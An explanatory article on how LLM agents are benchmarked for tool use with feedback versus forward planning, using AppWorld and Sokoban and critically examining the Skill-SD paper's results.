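# Measuring LLM agents by tool use with feedback and by planning ahead

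## Agents, feedback and mistakes that cannot be undone

An LLM agent is a large language model that acts in an environment over many steps, usually by calling software tools, and sees the result of each step before taking the next. Researchers test such agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, each with an environment and a scoring rule. Some evaluations report two benchmarks side by side, on the theory that they test different abilities. The 2026 paper Skill-SD, for example, pairs AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web apps, with Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. In the app tasks, an agent can usually repair a mistake once it sees the result. In Sokoban, one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so the agent has to think ahead.

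An everyday task illustrates the ideas behind such a pairing. A user asks an agent to find an evening next week when two friends, Priya and Tom, are free, book a table for three, and email both friends the details. The user allows £40 for deposits, and every restaurant in town requires a non-refundable £30 deposit. The agent has tools for reading the three calendars, searching for restaurants, making a booking and sending email.

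An episode is one attempt at this task, from the first tool call to success, failure or time-out. The task's horizon is the number of steps it needs, here about seven. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) treats the horizon as a property of the task, whoever attempts it. An agent may take many more steps than the task needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. A long log may therefore result from a hard task or a clumsy attempt.

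A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into tool calls, feeds the results back, stores what must persist between steps, and sets the step limit and retry rules. Wang and colleagues count the harness as part of the "agent", while Chen and colleagues do not. Either way, a benchmark score reflects both the model and the harness. According to Chen and colleagues, the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness.

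Agents are often scored with a state-based check, which tests the final state of the environment and ignores how the agent reached it. For the dinner, the check would test whether there is a booking on an evening when all three people are free, and whether the right details are in both friends' inboxes. An agent can pass such a check by luck. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a database benchmark in which an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores the same as one that looked it up.

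### Reacting to results and planning ahead

An agent can do most of the dinner task by reacting to one result at a time. It reads Priya's calendar, finds Tuesday taken, checks Wednesday, asks a restaurant for a table, learns it is full and tries another. This is feedback-driven tool use, in which each step depends on what the last one returned. Most mistakes waste only a call or two.

The deposit is different because the £40 covers only one booking. An agent that books Wednesday before opening Tom's calendar will get clear feedback about its mistake, but only after it has spent the money. To avoid the mistake, it has to work out what the booking would rule out and see that it needs to check all three calendars first. Deliberative forward planning means working out the consequences of a sequence of actions before taking the first one. Planning alone is not enough, because the agent can't deduce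 what is in Tom's calendar.

Most agents both use feedback from tools and plan ahead. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the ReAct pattern, in which an agent alternates between reasoning and tool calls. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) describes the usual loop as plan, act, observe, re-plan. An agent may make a simple plan, follow it until something unexpected happens, and then replan, meaning it makes a new plan. A model that reasons before each call can also do a lot of planning ahead within a single logged step, so the list of actions often doesn't show how much the agent planned.

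Failure on a long task does not necessarily mean that the planning was bad. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separate planning (deciding which steps to take, and in what order) from execution (carrying them out). They gave models a dictionary of words with number values and told them at every turn which word to look up. The models only had to keep a running total, so they had nothing to plan. Most of them got the first step right almost every time. But without step-by-step reasoning, even the best of the group, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. Models that reasoned first went much further, and GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps.

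### What can still be reached

Whether an agent can undo a mistake depends on which states it can reach from its current one. A state is a full description of the environment at one moment, including what the calendars contain, which bookings exist, who has received which email, and how much deposit money remains. In classical planning theory, one state is reachable from another if some sequence of available actions leads to it. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (Faber, Morak and Chrpa, 2021) uses this definition and calls an action reversible when other actions can restore the original state. An action is irreversible when no sequence of available actions can do so.

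A dead end is a state from which no sequence of actions reaches the goal. Hoffmann (2011), in *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, describes it as a state with infinite goal distance, where goal distance is the number of actions on the shortest path to a goal state.

An action can be irreversible without leading to a dead end, a state from which the goal can no longer be reached. Suppose the agent emails Priya the wrong time. Nobody can recall the email, so every later state will include the fact that she received it. But the agent can send a correction, she arrives at the right time, and the task succeeds. Booking the wrong evening is also irreversible, but it leaves only £10, which no restaurant will accept, so the task fails. Hoffmann calls a state space "harmless" if it contains moves that no single action reverses but the goal stays reachable from every state. Faber and colleagues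 write only that irreversible actions *might* lead to dead ends.

A solvable task that has a dead end must contain at least one irreversible action. If every action were reversible, an agent could get back to the start from any state it reached, and then go on to the goal.

Whether a state is a dead end also depends on what counts as the goal. If the check on the dinner task allowed exactly one email per friend, the wrong email to Priya would create a dead end after all. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) includes dead ends of this kind. Its agents carry out business operations such as renewing a subscription, and in the main experiment the connection drops after the operation has gone through but before the confirmation arrives. Agents that simply tried again duplicated the effect, for instance by charging a customer twice, in 53% of trials. The check allows no duplicates, so an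 agent can no longer pass after a second charge.

A recoverable error is a mistake after which the agent can still reach the goal within the step limit, meaning that the shortest path from the new state to the goal is no longer than the number of steps left. Sending a wrong email is recoverable with ten steps left but not on the last step, even though the resulting state is not a dead end.

To fix a recoverable error, an agent first has to notice it. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the log before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

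### How small error rates compound

Suppose a task takes n steps, each step goes wrong with probability q, and any error is fatal. The agent succeeds only if every step goes right:

P(success) = (1 − q)^n

With q = 0.02 and n = 40, the chance of finishing the task is 0.98^40, or about 45%, so an agent that gets 98% of its steps right fails more than half of its 40-step tasks.

Now let the agent repair a share r of its errors. A step goes right with probability 1 − q, goes wrong and gets repaired with probability qr, and goes wrong for good with probability q(1 − r). Only an unrepaired error ends the attempt, so

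P(success) = (1 − q(1 − r))^n

With r = 0.9, the chance of a fatal error falls from 0.02 to 0.002 per step, and success over 40 steps rises to about 92%. Repairing nine errors in ten has the same effect as making a tenth as many. Sinha and colleagues derive a formula for the task length at which success drops to one half, ln(0.5)/ln(p), where p is the chance that an agent without repair gets each step right. With p = 0.98, that length is about 34 steps. If p is instead the chance of getting past a step without a lasting error, the same formula gives about 346 steps with r = 0.9, roughly a tenfold increase.

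The value of r depends on both the environment's tolerance of mistakes and the agent's skill at fixing them. If half of all errors lead to dead ends, r cannot exceed 0.5 however good the agent is at repairs, and the success rate in the example cannot exceed 0.99^40, about 67%. Raising that limit requires a lower q, which means the agent must choose the right step more often. The relative value of recovery and foresight therefore depends on the task.

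Measured values of r are well below 0.9, at least for small models. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) had a stronger model judge the steps of Qwen3-8B on two tool-use benchmarks. About 19.5% of steps contained an error, and Qwen3-8B later repaired 18.7% of those. With r = 0.187 in place of 0.9, success in the worked example is about 52%, not much better than with no repair. Sah and colleagues measured recovery by running each task twice, once normally and once with an injected fault. Two small open models succeeded in 83.5% of normal runs, but they also succeeded with the fault in only 46.7% of those cases. Commercial models showed the same kind of gap in follow-up tests.

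Finding r requires an experiment of this sort, because an ordinary success rate reveals only the product q(1 − r). An agent that errs on 2% of steps and never repairs anything has the same success curve as one that errs on 20% and repairs nine errors in ten. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant rate of failure per minute of human working time fitted data from the research organisation METR. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. But under the formula above, success declines exponentially with or without repair, so the shape of the curve can't show that agents recover poorly.

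The formulas rest on two assumptions that real agents often break. The first is that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. When Sinha and colleagues planted mistakes in a model's record of its own earlier answers, its later answers got worse, though models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect. Wang and colleagues cite a similar pattern in a coding agent, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. If the error rate changes from step to step, (1 − q)^n becomes a product of separate terms, (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)⋯(1 − qₙ). *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) uses this form for the probability that an agent avoids states from which it cannot return to the start.

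Measured curves don't settle how far agents depart from a constant failure rate. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), geometric decay, the shape that the formulas predict, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Ord changed position in 2026, concluding from METR's data that failure rates decline as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, replies that curves of success against task length cannot support that conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape. Suppose half the tasks have an error rate of 1% per step, half have a rate of 10%, and every error is fatal. Average success is 63% at 10 steps and 47% at 20, whereas a single constant rate that gave 63% at 10 steps would give 39% at 20. The rate seems to fall even though it is constant within every task. Chen and colleagues call independent compounding a useful null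 model and not a confirmed law, which seems right.

The other assumption is that repairs take no extra steps. Suppose instead that each repair in the worked example takes five, none of which can itself go wrong. A limit of 40 steps allows no repairs, and success falls back to 45%. A limit of 45 allows one repair and gives 77%, a limit of 50 allows two and gives 89%, and success approaches the full 92% only with higher limits. Checking for errors also uses up steps. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian note that an agent that spends extra turns on verification in WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, risks hitting the step limit and getting no credit. With a tight enough limit, an agent can therefore fail because of mistakes it could otherwise have undone.

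Researchers disagree about how to test agents. Some want agents scored both on tasks with feedback and on tasks that require planning ahead. Others want a separate test of planning, since an agent that can keep correcting itself may never have to plan. Still others give priority to recovery from mistakes, arguing that something always goes wrong in a long task. The choice depends on whether the two kinds of task draw on one ability or two, whether reversibility is what distinguishes them, and what anyone can conclude about general competence from two scores.

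## How AppWorld and Sokoban test an agent

Two concrete tests make these questions easier to judge. In *Skill-SD*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained and tested a small language model on AppWorld and Sokoban. A patient reader could run an episode of either by hand.

### AppWorld

In AppWorld, an agent does digital chores for a fictitious user. *ProST* (2025) lists the nine simulated apps: Amazon, Spotify, Gmail, Venmo (payments), Splitwise (shared expenses), Todoist (to-do lists), SimpleNote, a phone and a file system. The agent operates them through 457 APIs, each a command that a program can call, such as logging in or showing a playlist. The apps use a database of 101 tables and about 370,000 rows, which represents the digital lives of around 100 invented people.

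In each turn, the agent writes some reasoning and a short piece of Python, the environment runs the code, and the agent reads the output or error message before writing the next piece. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that take dozens of turns on one task. The agent doesn't need to know the 457 commands in advance because it can print the list of apps, the commands in one app, or the specification of a single command. An episode ends when the agent calls a command that marks the task as complete or reaches the turn limit.

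According to *ProST*, the average AppWorld task involves 1.8 apps, 9.8 API calls and about 50 lines of code. The agent can make many calls in one turn because its code can loop. *Skill-SD* includes a full episode in which the agent had to save a user's Spotify library to a file and then close the Spotify account. It finished in 13 turns, and in one of them it looked up the details of every song. Two calls failed, one because the agent passed an access token that the command did not accept and the other because it left out a username. Each time, it read the specification and tried again. The errors and the reading took four turns. The order of the two jobs mattered more, because an agent that closed the account first could probably no longer have read the songs.

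After each episode, AppWorld runs hand-written tests on the final state of the database to check that the right things have changed and that nothing else has. The main score, task goal completion, is the share of tasks in which the final state passes every test. Princeton HAL's *AppWorld Challenge Leaderboard* and Skill-SD call this accuracy. Tasks are grouped into scenarios of three similar tasks. A stricter score, scenario goal completion, counts a scenario only if the agent passes all three of its tasks.

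The full benchmark has 750 tasks in 250 scenarios: 105 for training, 60 for development, 168 in a normal test set and 417 in a harder one. Each task in the harder set uses at least one app that does not appear in the training tasks. *ProST* reports that only 90 of the training tasks and 57 of the development tasks load, which explains the unusual numbers in Skill-SD. Researchers normally use a development set to make choices during development and keep the test sets for final scores. Skill-SD reports its AppWorld results on the development set, so they are not directly comparable with leaderboard figures.

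The software that runs the apps can also affect scores. If the server crashes mid-episode, the agent gets a zero under all-or-nothing scoring, just as if it had failed the task. Pu and colleagues found that training runs stalled near 47% while their server was silently corrupting episodes. Comparable runs reached 73–74% after they stabilised the server.

### A payment with two possible mistakes

The following task is invented, but it follows the pattern of the real ones. A user called Maya writes: "Sam paid for Friday's pizza. Send Sam my share on Venmo with the note 'pizza'." Maya has two contacts called Sam, Sam Lind and Sam Okafor. A text message from Sam Okafor's number gives Maya's share as $14. Four tests check the result:

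- Sam Okafor has received $14 from Maya.
- A payment to Sam Okafor carries the note "pizza".
- Nobody else has received money from Maya.
- Nothing else in any app has changed.

A careful agent could finish in six turns:

1. It prints Maya's saved passwords and logs in to the phone and to Venmo.
2. It searches Friday's messages for "pizza" and finds the amount and the sender's number.
3. It looks up that number in the contacts and finds Sam Okafor's email address.
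4. It reads the specification of the payment command.
5. It sends $14 to that address with the note.
6. It marks the task as complete.

Suppose the agent skips the specification and gives the payment command a phone number instead of the required email address. The call fails without moving any money or changing the database, and the error message names the missing field. The agent then reads the specification, corrects the call and finishes in seven turns instead of six.

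Now suppose that in turn 3 the agent searches the contacts for "Sam" instead of for the number, and pays the first result, Sam Lind. The call is well formed, so the environment returns a confirmation rather than an error. Assume that Venmo payments in this simulation cannot be cancelled. The agent may notice the mistake a turn later and pay Sam Okafor as well, but it is already in a dead end. Although 35 of its 40 turns remain, the third test will fail whatever it does, because even a refund from Sam Lind would leave the original payment on record.

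Skill-SD also reports a completion rate, which gives partial credit. If a task has K conditions, and c_k is 1 when condition k holds at the end and 0 when it does not, the completion rate for the task is

R = (c₁ + c₂ + ⋯ + c_K) / K

An agent that pays Sam Lind and never notices the mistake meets only the last of Maya's four conditions and gets 25%. If it then pays Sam Okafor too, it gets 75%, though its accuracy on the task is still zero. An agent that does nothing gets 50%, because it has paid nobody by mistake and changed nothing else. An agent can therefore have a completion rate well above zero without achieving anything. Pu and colleagues trained their agent on all-or-nothing scores partly because a run can pass some of the tests even if its overall approach is wrong.

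### Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player, a warehouse keeper, has to push every box onto a target square. The player moves up, down, left or right, one square at a time. Walking into a box pushes it one square further if the square beyond it is free. The player cannot pull boxes or push two at once.

A wrong push in Sokoban can make a level unsolvable because players can't pull boxes. If they could, they could undo any push immediately by stepping backwards and taking the box with them, and no solvable level would contain a dead end. Instead, they have to walk round to the far side of the box and push it back, which works only if the far side is an open square they can reach.

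In Sokoban, a box in a corner can't be moved again. It has walls on two adjacent sides, and to push it away from either wall, the player would have to stand inside that wall. Unless the corner is a target, the level is lost. The player can still push a box along a long straight wall but not away from it, so the level is also lost if that box needs to reach a target away from the wall.

Two boxes can also trap each other. The small level below uses the text symbols from the Skill-SD prompt: # is a wall, _ is floor, 0 is a target, X is a box and P is the player. The letters and numbers around the edge are only coordinates.

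```
    a b c d
  # # # # # #
1 # 0 0 X _ #
2 # # X _ _ #
3 # _ P _ _ #
4 # _ _ _ _ #
  # # # # # #
```

The player stands on b3, directly below a box, and a target is directly above that box. Pushing up, the obvious move, loses the level even though it puts the box on b1, one of the two targets. The boxes are then side by side on b1 and c1, with a wall above them. The player can't push either box down, because that would mean standing in the wall, or sideways, because each box blocks the other. Neither box can move again, so the target on a1 stays empty.

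To avoid this, the player has to notice that a1 has only one way in. The square below it is a wall, so a box can reach a1 only by way of b1, and the box on c1 has to go through before anything else occupies b1. The solution takes eleven moves:

| Moves | Player's path | What happens to the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4: right, right, up, up | b3, c3, d3, d2, d1 | Nothing |
| 5: left | d1 to c1 | The box on c1 moves to b1 |
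| 6: left | c1 to b1 | The same box moves on to a1 |
| 7–10: right, down, down, left | b1, c1, c2, c3, b3 | Nothing |
| 11: up | b3 to b2 | The box on b2 moves to b1, and the level is solved |

This level allows only two first pushes, the fatal one and the one in move 5. Some mistakes can be undone. After move 6 the player stands on b1, directly above the remaining box. Moving down from there pushes the box to b3, but the player can walk round to b4 and push it back up, finishing in 13 moves instead of 11.

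Sokoban also gives feedback, because the agent sees an updated map after every move. But after the push that makes the puzzle unsolvable, the map shows a box on a target and no sign that anything is wrong. The payment to Sam Lind likewise produced an ordinary confirmation.

### What the complexity result covers

Papers that use Sokoban often mention that it is PSPACE-complete. For example, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1997 proof by Culberson. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, with no limit on time. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is in PSPACE and every other problem in PSPACE can be efficiently converted into it. A fast general method for deciding which Sokoban levels are solvable would therefore yield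 a fast method for every problem in PSPACE, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

The theorem concerns levels of unlimited size, so it doesn't show that any particular small level is hard. A 6 by 6 room has at most 16 open squares inside its outer walls. Two identical boxes can occupy them in 120 ways, and the player can then stand on any of the 14 squares left, which makes at most 1,680 arrangements. A simple search program could check all of them in well under a second. Even a 10 by 10 room with four boxes has at most about 38 million. A language model has to track positions on a map made of text characters and look ahead in its own reasoning, without a search program. It may fail on a 6 by 6 level for those reasons, but not because of Sokoban's general complexity.

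### Building levels backwards

Sokoban level generators start from the solved position, because placing boxes and targets at random would produce many unsolvable levels. *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Weber, Racanière et al., 2017) describes the procedure, and Skill-SD uses gym-sokoban, a public program that works in much the same way.

The generator starts with a solid block of wall and clears floor along a random walk, which changes direction with probability 0.35 at each step and leaves the outer walls intact. It then picks random floor squares for the targets and the player, puts a box on every target, and plays the game in reverse, with the player pulling boxes instead of pushing them. A depth-first search, which follows one line of moves as far as it can before backing up to try another, explores the positions that reverse play can reach. Because each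 pull is a push in reverse, reversing the moves that led to a position gives a solution from that position.

The eleven-move level fits this scheme. The boxes start on a1 and b1, and the player starts on b2. The player steps down to b3, pulling the box on b1 to b2, then walks round to b1, pulls the other box two squares right to c1, and walks back to b3. These eleven moves are the solution in reverse.

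Among the positions it finds, the generator keeps the one with the highest score:

score = (number of switches from pulling one box to pulling another) × (total distance of the boxes from their targets)

Each box's distance is the number of horizontal and vertical steps from the target on which it started. The example level has one switch and distances of 2 and 1, so it scores 1 × (2 + 1) = 3. A position with a box or the player on a target scores zero. The formula gives higher scores to levels in which the player has to go back and forth between boxes, but Weber and colleagues note that it doesn't guarantee difficulty.

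The search depth is the maximum number of reverse moves, so it sets an upper limit on the length of the solution, although Skill-SD describes it as controlling the solution's minimum complexity. A level generated at depth 25 has a solution of at most 25 moves, and it may have a much shorter one, because the search can lead to a position only a few moves from the goal. The eleven-move level could be generated at depth 15 or at depth 25. Deeper searches probably give harder levels on average, but a depth of 25 does not mean that an agent has to think 25 moves ahead.

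The search depth is also separate from the number of moves the agent may make. *Follow the Winners* (2026) uses rooms with a single box and a search depth of 30, and notes that the depth sets the complexity of the puzzle, not the length of the episode.

### How a puzzle game became a test of planning

Hiroyuki Imabayashi created Sokoban in Japan in 1981. In 2017, Weber and colleagues used it to test whether an agent does better if it can imagine the results of its moves. Sokoban then became a common test for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error.

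The baseline was a neural network that chose each move directly from the picture of the level. The new agent had an additional network that predicted the next picture after a given move. Before each real move, the agent simulated one five-step future for each possible action and used these futures as extra input to its decision. It solved 85% of 10 by 10 levels with four boxes, while the baseline solved less than 60%.

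The extra network also made the agent bigger, so Weber and colleagues ran controls. A baseline with slightly more parameters than the new agent solved 70% of levels. An agent with the same design whose "prediction" merely copied the current picture did far worse than the new agent. Longer simulations helped, and with 15 steps the agent solved more than 90%. Solutions averaged about 50 moves, so 15 steps covered only part of one, but a few steps are often enough to reveal a push that can't be undone. The generator kept producing new levels, and less than 0.7% of 40 million were repeats, which rules out memorised solutions. These results are good evidence that looking ahead helps in Sokoban.

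An agent with a high Sokoban score does not necessarily look ahead. Later agents did well without a separate network for predicting the future, and they might have relied on learned rules of thumb. Bush and colleagues found that one of these agents had learned to plan, although nobody had built planning into it. From its internal activity, they could predict which way it would next push a box from each square. Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets, and the agent revised routes that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers altered the internal plans, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly.

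Researchers then used Sokoban to test language models. *RAGEN* (2025), a system for training LLM agents, includes it as its example of planning with irreversible moves, alongside a gambling task, a slippery grid called Frozen Lake and a simulated web shop. Its successor, *RAGEN-2* (2026), uses Sokoban for the same purpose as one of seven environments.

Sokoban levels have become smaller, and the episode rules now differ from paper to paper, so a score means little without these details. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) uses 6 by 6 rooms with one box. It nominally allows 100 steps, but the agent gets only three turns of up to three moves each, so it can make at most nine moves on puzzles that need at least five. To solve one, it has to commit to several moves before it sees a new map. *Follow the Winners* shows the agent a picture of the room instead of a text map.

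### The settings in Skill-SD

| | AppWorld | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks for evaluation | 57 development tasks | 64 levels, 6 by 6 rooms, 2 boxes, search depth 25 |
| Tasks for training | 90 | 96 levels: 30% at depth 15, 50% at depth 20, 20% at depth 25 |
| Limit | 40 turns | 40 steps |
| What one turn or step allows | A piece of code with any number of calls | One move |
| Accuracy | Share of tasks that pass every test | Share of levels with both boxes on targets |
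| Completion rate | Average share of tests passed | Average share of boxes on targets |

AppWorld's limit of 40 turns allows far more action than Sokoban's limit of 40 moves. An AppWorld agent can make dozens of calls in one turn, which saves turns but also lets it make dozens of mistakes before it sees a result. Every Sokoban level has a solution of at most 25 moves, so an agent has at least 15 to spare. Those are enough for detours and for correcting a mistake like the one after move 6, but they can't free a box stuck in a corner.

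Limits on turns and text affect scores. Pu and colleagues trained an AppWorld agent with a limit of 50 turns. Its score on the harder test set rose from 54.6% to 66.1% when they allowed 100 turns and more text, and also adjusted how the model sampled its output.

The prompts also matter. The Skill-SD prompt for AppWorld contains a worked example and an instruction to read each command's specification before using it. The Sokoban prompt explains the rules and warns against pushing boxes into corners or against walls. These are the most common dead ends, but the prompt doesn't mention the kind in which two boxes block each other. It also includes the instruction "don't overthink it", which is odd for a test of deliberate planning.

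The completion rate for Sokoban measures how many boxes are on targets, not whether the level is still solvable. In the example level, the losing first push scores 50%, while never moving scores 0%. Wang and colleagues also used this rate as the reward when training their model, so a losing push could receive half the reward of a full solution.

Weber and colleagues also rewarded boxes on targets, but they penalized failure heavily. Their agent received 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, lost 1 for pushing one off, lost 0.1 for every step, and received 10 for finishing the level, with a limit of 120 steps. The eleven-move solution scores 10.9. The fatal push followed by 119 useless steps scores −11, only slightly better than the −12 for never touching a box.

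Accuracy and completion rate together recover some of the lost detail. Before training, the model in Skill-SD had an accuracy of 12.5% on Sokoban and a completion rate of 32.0%. With 64 levels and two boxes in each, it therefore solved 8 levels and ended another 25 with exactly one box on a target. The model may have reached a dead end in some of those 25 and run out of moves in others, but the two scores cannot distinguish these cases.

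## The case for testing agents on both

An agent can raise its AppWorld score by making fewer mistakes or by repairing more of them. In Sokoban, many mistakes can't be repaired, so the agent mostly has to make fewer of them. If a new training method raises both scores, it has probably done more than teach the agent to retry.

When a test lets an agent repair its errors, a higher success rate could mean that the agent makes fewer errors or that it repairs more of them. A second test that allows no repairs can show which. Suppose an agent errs on 5% of steps and repairs half of its errors, so that it finishes 36% of 40-step tasks. One training method halves the error rate to 2.5%. Another keeps the error rate at 5% but raises the share of errors repaired to three quarters. Both methods raise the success rate to 60%. On 40-step tasks that allow no repairs, the first method raises the success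 rate from 13% to 36%, while the second leaves it at 13%.

A method can also help only in Sokoban. Training an agent to work out every move from the opening map might help there, because the map shows everything and each move has a predictable effect. It would help much less in AppWorld, where the agent can't know a friend's email address until it looks it up.

Skill-SD also bases its choice on how easily an agent can recover from errors in each environment. Many papers give less justification, but Skill-SD doesn't test this reason by counting how many AppWorld errors its agents repaired.

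### Training an agent on lessons from its own attempts

Skill-SD starts with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open model with 4 billion parameters. It builds on a standard form of reinforcement learning called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the model makes several attempts at the same task, here four, and training makes the better ones more likely. An attempt with reward R_i gets the score

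A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

where the mean and standard deviation cover the four attempts. A positive score makes the attempt more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

The reward in Skill-SD is the completion rate. Suppose the four attempts at Maya's pizza payment end with a payment to the wrong Sam (25%), no payment (50%), payments to both Sams (75%) and the correct payment (100%). Training encourages the two attempts above the 62.5% average, including the one that paid both Sams. Training also treats every step of an attempt alike, so if an agent looks up the right address and then sends the wrong amount, the lookup is discouraged along with the payment.

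Skill-SD adds guidance about individual steps. After each attempt, a separate language model, ByteDance's Seed1.8, reads the log and writes a short lesson on what worked, what went wrong, and how best to do the task. In the lesson from the Spotify episode, Seed1.8 attributes both failed calls to the agent not reading the specifications first, and advises exporting the songs before closing the account.

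A copy of the model, called the teacher, gets these lessons in its prompt. The model in training, called the student, makes the attempts without them. For each token (a word or part of a word) that the student wrote, the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write the same thing. Training then uses the quantity

ℓ = ln(π_student(y) / π_teacher(y))

where y is the token and each π is a probability. Suppose the student tries to log in without a username. It gave that choice a probability of 0.6, but the teacher, which has the lesson, gives it 0.1. Then ℓ = ln 6, or about 1.8, and training makes the student less likely to do it again. A negative ℓ has the opposite effect. On average, these adjustments reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence from student to teacher, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

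D = Σ π_student(y) ln(π_student(y) / π_teacher(y))

The sum runs over every token the student could have written. Researchers call this self-distillation because the model learns from a version of itself. Skill-SD gives it a weight of 0.001, compared with 1 for the ordinary GRPO objective. After each round of training, the student's new parameters are copied to the teacher. At test time, the student works without lessons.

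### What the second score adds

Wang and colleagues compared Skill-SD with the base model and three simpler methods. The table shows accuracy, with the completion rate in brackets.

| Method | AppWorld | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.8% (39.1%) | 12.5% (32.0%) |
| Self-distillation without rewards | 22.8% (59.7%) | 21.9% (37.5%) |
| Standard reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 50.9% (76.3%) | 51.6% (68.8%) |
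| GRPO with lessons in the agent's own prompt | 42.1% (76.1%) | 20.3% (37.5%) |
| Skill-SD | 64.9% (84.9%) | 62.5% (71.1%) |

For Skill-SD, Sokoban mostly confirms the AppWorld result. Skill-SD solved 8 more of 57 AppWorld tasks than standard reinforcement learning (14.0 points) and 7 more of 64 Sokoban levels (10.9 points). With so few tasks, much of either gain alone could be due to chance.

The Sokoban result is also cleaner than the AppWorld result. Wang and colleagues tried four weights for self-distillation on AppWorld. A weight of 0.001 gave a completion rate of 81.2%, while 0.005 gave 74.7%, 0.0005 gave 76.0%, and 0.01 made training unstable. They seem to have compared these weights on the same 57 development tasks that they used for the final scores, which would favour Skill-SD on AppWorld. They report no such search on Sokoban. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language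 Models* (2026) also excludes two of the 57 AppWorld tasks because of bugs in their definitions. Skill-SD includes them, but they can account for at most 3.5 percentage points.

Testing on both benchmarks matters most for the method that puts lessons in the agent's own prompt. This method scores about 9 points lower than standard reinforcement learning on AppWorld and 31 points lower on Sokoban. Its completion rate on AppWorld is almost the same as without lessons, so a researcher who used only AppWorld might conclude that the lessons do little harm. On Sokoban, the lessons remove most of the benefit of training. Standard reinforcement learning solved 25 more levels than the base model, while the version with lessons solved only 5 more.

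Skill-SD's main explanation is that the agent trains with lessons but takes the test without them. The AppWorld results fit this account, because the method had the highest training accuracy of any method but did poorly on the development tasks. On Sokoban, however, it did badly even in training, when the agent had its lessons. Skill-SD suggests that the lessons disrupt spatial reasoning. Testing the trained agent both with and without lessons would help separate the two explanations. *Bidirectional Context Self-Distillation for Reinforcement Learning of Skill-Based LLM Agents* (2026) does this for a similar method, and *SKILLC* (2026) tracks the gap between the two conditions during training, but neither uses Sokoban.

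Lessons in the prompt don't always ruin performance on Sokoban. In *RetroAgent*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on levels of the same size, with lessons in the prompt for half of the attempts. The agent also earned extra reward for attempts that seemed to make more progress than its past success rate suggested. It kept its lessons at test time. The success rate was 11.2% with standard reinforcement learning and 32.6% with the new method, or 38.3% when training also covered the agent's reflections on its attempts. The 11.2% is far below the 51.6% for standard reinforcement learning in Skill-SD, even though the room size and the number of boxes match.

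RetroAgent changed several things at once, so its gain on Sokoban may not come from the lessons. Zhang and colleagues tested the components separately only on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and those results may not carry over to Sokoban. With a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, training the reflections raised success on WebShop from 71.9% to 80.5% but lowered it on Sokoban from 39.1% to 24.5%. Anyone who used WebShop to decide whether to train the reflections would have picked the worse version for Sokoban.

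### When the teacher makes the attempts

Wang and colleagues also varied their own method, changing which model makes the training attempts and whether the teacher takes on the student's new parameters or stays frozen.

| Who makes the attempts | Teacher | AppWorld | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Updated (Skill-SD) | 64.9% (84.9%) | 62.5% (71.1%) |
| Student | Frozen | 49.1% (79.0%) | 50.0% (63.3%) |
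| Teacher | Frozen | 45.6% (78.8%) | 12.5% (31.3%) |
| Teacher | Updated | 42.1% (76.5%) | 10.9% (32.0%) |

Freezing the teacher lowers scores by similar amounts on both benchmarks. Having the frozen teacher also make the attempts lowers the score by only two more tasks on AppWorld, but by 24 more levels on Sokoban, where the model does no better than before training.

When the teacher made the attempts, training collapsed partway through in both environments. The student was learning from text it hadn't written, so training had to correct for the difference by weighting each token by π_student(y)/π_teacher(y). These weights become erratic as the two models' probabilities diverge. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.02, its weight is 25, so a few unusual tokens can dominate an update.

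Skill-SD concludes that this mismatch does more harm the harder a task is to reverse. This is plausible, because extra errors do more damage when an agent can't repair them. By the compounding formula, raising the error rate from 2% to 5% lowers success over 40 steps from 92% to 82% if the agent repairs nine errors in ten, and from 45% to 13% if it repairs none.

But the reported scores are poor evidence for this conclusion. According to a footnote to the table, the scores for the teacher-led versions come from a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, from before the collapse. Yet the text cites the same scores, 12.5% and 45.6%, to show how severe the collapse was. If the footnote is right, the Sokoban score shows that the model had learned almost nothing, not that it lost what it had learned, since its completion rate was also no better than the base model's.

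That would conflict with another statement in the paper, that the teacher-led versions performed strongly early in training in both environments. One possible explanation is that the teacher performed strongly with lessons in its prompt, and the student never learned to do as well without them. The paper plots the training curves, but neither its text nor its appendix gives accuracy figures from after the collapse.

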